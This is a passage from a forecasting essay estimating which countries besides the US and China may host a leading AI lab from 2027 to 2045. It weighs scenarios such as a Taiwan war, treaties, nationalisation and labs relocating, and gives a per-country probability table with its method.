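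The same system could help latecomers if its makers sold access, because a country could then rent the research skill it lacks. How much of that skill it could use would still depend on its chips and electricity. This favours, for example, the Emirates over Israel, which has good researchers but much less computing power.

### If there is a war over Taiwan

A war would stop most new supplies of AI chips. It could briefly help a few third countries pass the compute tests, since the largest training run might stop growing while their existing clusters kept working. South Korea would gain most if its own chip plants survived. Japan's Rapidus would become far more valuable.

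The risk of war is too large to ignore. In an autumn 2025 survey, the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* found growing concern about a conflict over Taiwan, and 40 per cent of respondents expected another world war within ten years. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 53 per cent thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands.

### If governments take control

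A treaty could either help newcomers reach the frontier or keep them out. A limit on the size of training runs would stop the leaders from going further, and others could then catch up. A treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might instead let existing leaders continue and bar newcomers. Respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations survey seem to have found the second version plausible, since 43 per cent expected a binding treaty to concentrate capabilities. On the page for Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*, 106 forecasters give a 40 per cent chance that the United States will restrict computing capacity before 2050.

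Manifold traders gave a 43 per cent chance that the United States or Britain will nationalise a frontier lab by 2035. An American nationalisation would probably lead the American government to guard its models and chips more closely. If Britain nationalised Google DeepMind, the lab would move from American to British ownership, which the American government and Google would both have strong reasons to prevent.

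### If a lab moves abroad

A country could come to host a leading lab without building one itself if an existing lab moved there, perhaps after a quarrel with its own government. In early 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* points out that Anthropic relies on data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, at least two of which have military contracts. Losing access to those data centres would have ended Anthropic's position as a leading lab, though Anthropic described the order differently.

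The episode gives an American lab a reason to leave, but it also shows that leaving would be hard, because American companies own the chips and Washington could stop a departing lab from using them. Most past company moves have been to the United States. Rocket Lab, for example, began in New Zealand and moved its headquarters to California to be near investors and customers, but kept launching rockets from New Zealand. A Chinese lab that wanted foreign customers and better chips might have more reason to leave. Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but it built on other labs' models and had no large training cluster to leave behind.

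### Estimates for each country

The table estimates the chance that each country will have a leading lab at some point from January 2027 to December 2045. These estimates are based on judgement, not a forecasting model. Only AI models released in that period count, so the training runs already completed in France and Switzerland do not. A lab belongs to the country where it has its headquarters, unless a foreign company controls it, in which case it belongs to that company's country. Google DeepMind therefore counts as American.

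The compute columns use the likely true size of the largest run, including runs that labs keep secret. Most of the hundredfold chances would be higher with public figures only. The capability column includes labs that improve someone else's open-weight model, so many countries have a better chance there than on the tenfold test.

South Korea's tenfold estimate shows the method. It gives a 45 per cent weight to a future in which growth in the largest runs slows sharply by about 2030, and South Korea passes in 60 per cent of those cases. A future in which costs race ahead well into the 2030s has a weight of 35 per cent and a 25 per cent chance. The remaining 20 per cent covers war, a restrictive treaty or leaders that pull away with AI research, with a 10 per cent chance:

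0.45 × 60% + 0.35 × 25% + 0.20 × 10% ≈ 38%

Different but reasonable weights would move the result several points either way, so the table gives 30 to 45 per cent.

| Country | Hundredfold test | Tenfold test | Capability test | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 90–97% | 30–50% | 75–90% | Mistral trains large models regularly and may already have passed on capability |
| South Korea | 90–97% | 30–45% | 70–85% | Several strong teams and a state-funded cluster, but no settled funding after 2027 |
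| United Arab Emirates | 80–90% | 25–45% | 40–60% | Plenty of chips, but mostly for American tenants and under American licences |
| Japan | 80–90% | 20–40% | 45–65% | SoftBank could pay for a lab if it stopped preferring OpenAI |
| Britain | 70–85% | 15–35% | 50–70% | Many experienced researchers, but little computing and a history of selling labs |
| Canada | 70–85% | 10–25% | 40–60% | Cohere has new money but still trails cheaper Korean rivals |
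| India | 65–85% | 15–35% | 35–55% | A much larger economy by the 2040s, but few experienced teams today |
| Germany | 60–80% | 10–25% | 30–50% | Large clusters and rich companies, but only a share in Cohere |
| Saudi Arabia | 55–75% | 10–25% | 20–40% | Enough money for a very large run, but a habit of relying on foreign developers |
| Israel | 45–70% | 5–15% | 30–50% | Excellent engineers, most of whom work for American companies or sell early |
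| Russia | 45–65% | 5–15% | 25–45% | Sber can train large models but can't legally buy the chips to keep up |
| Singapore | 30–50% | 3–10% | 20–40% | An attractive home for a lab that moves, but short of land and power |
| Switzerland | 25–50% | 2–8% | 10–25% | Universities able to make a large run, but no company aiming for the front |
| Australia | 25–50% | 3–10% | 10–25% | Money and land, but no team to fund |
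| Taiwan | 25–45% | 3–10% | 15–30% | Chips and engineers, but scarce power, the risk of war and customers it can't offend |
| Any other EU country | 45–70% | 5–15% | 25–45% | EFAI could settle in one of them, and the Netherlands has Nebius |
| At least one of the above | 97–99% | 65–80% | 85–95% | Many candidates, but the same events could shut them all out |

The midpoints of the tenfold column add up to about three countries. If the rows were independent, the chance of at least one country passing would be 97 per cent. The last row is much lower because a slowdown could allow six countries to pass at once, while a war or a runaway lead could prevent all of them from passing.

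France ranks first and Germany second on the 2023 question about the three most likely EU countries. The Netherlands ranks third because Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam, but its case is weak because Nebius rents out its chips instead of training large models.
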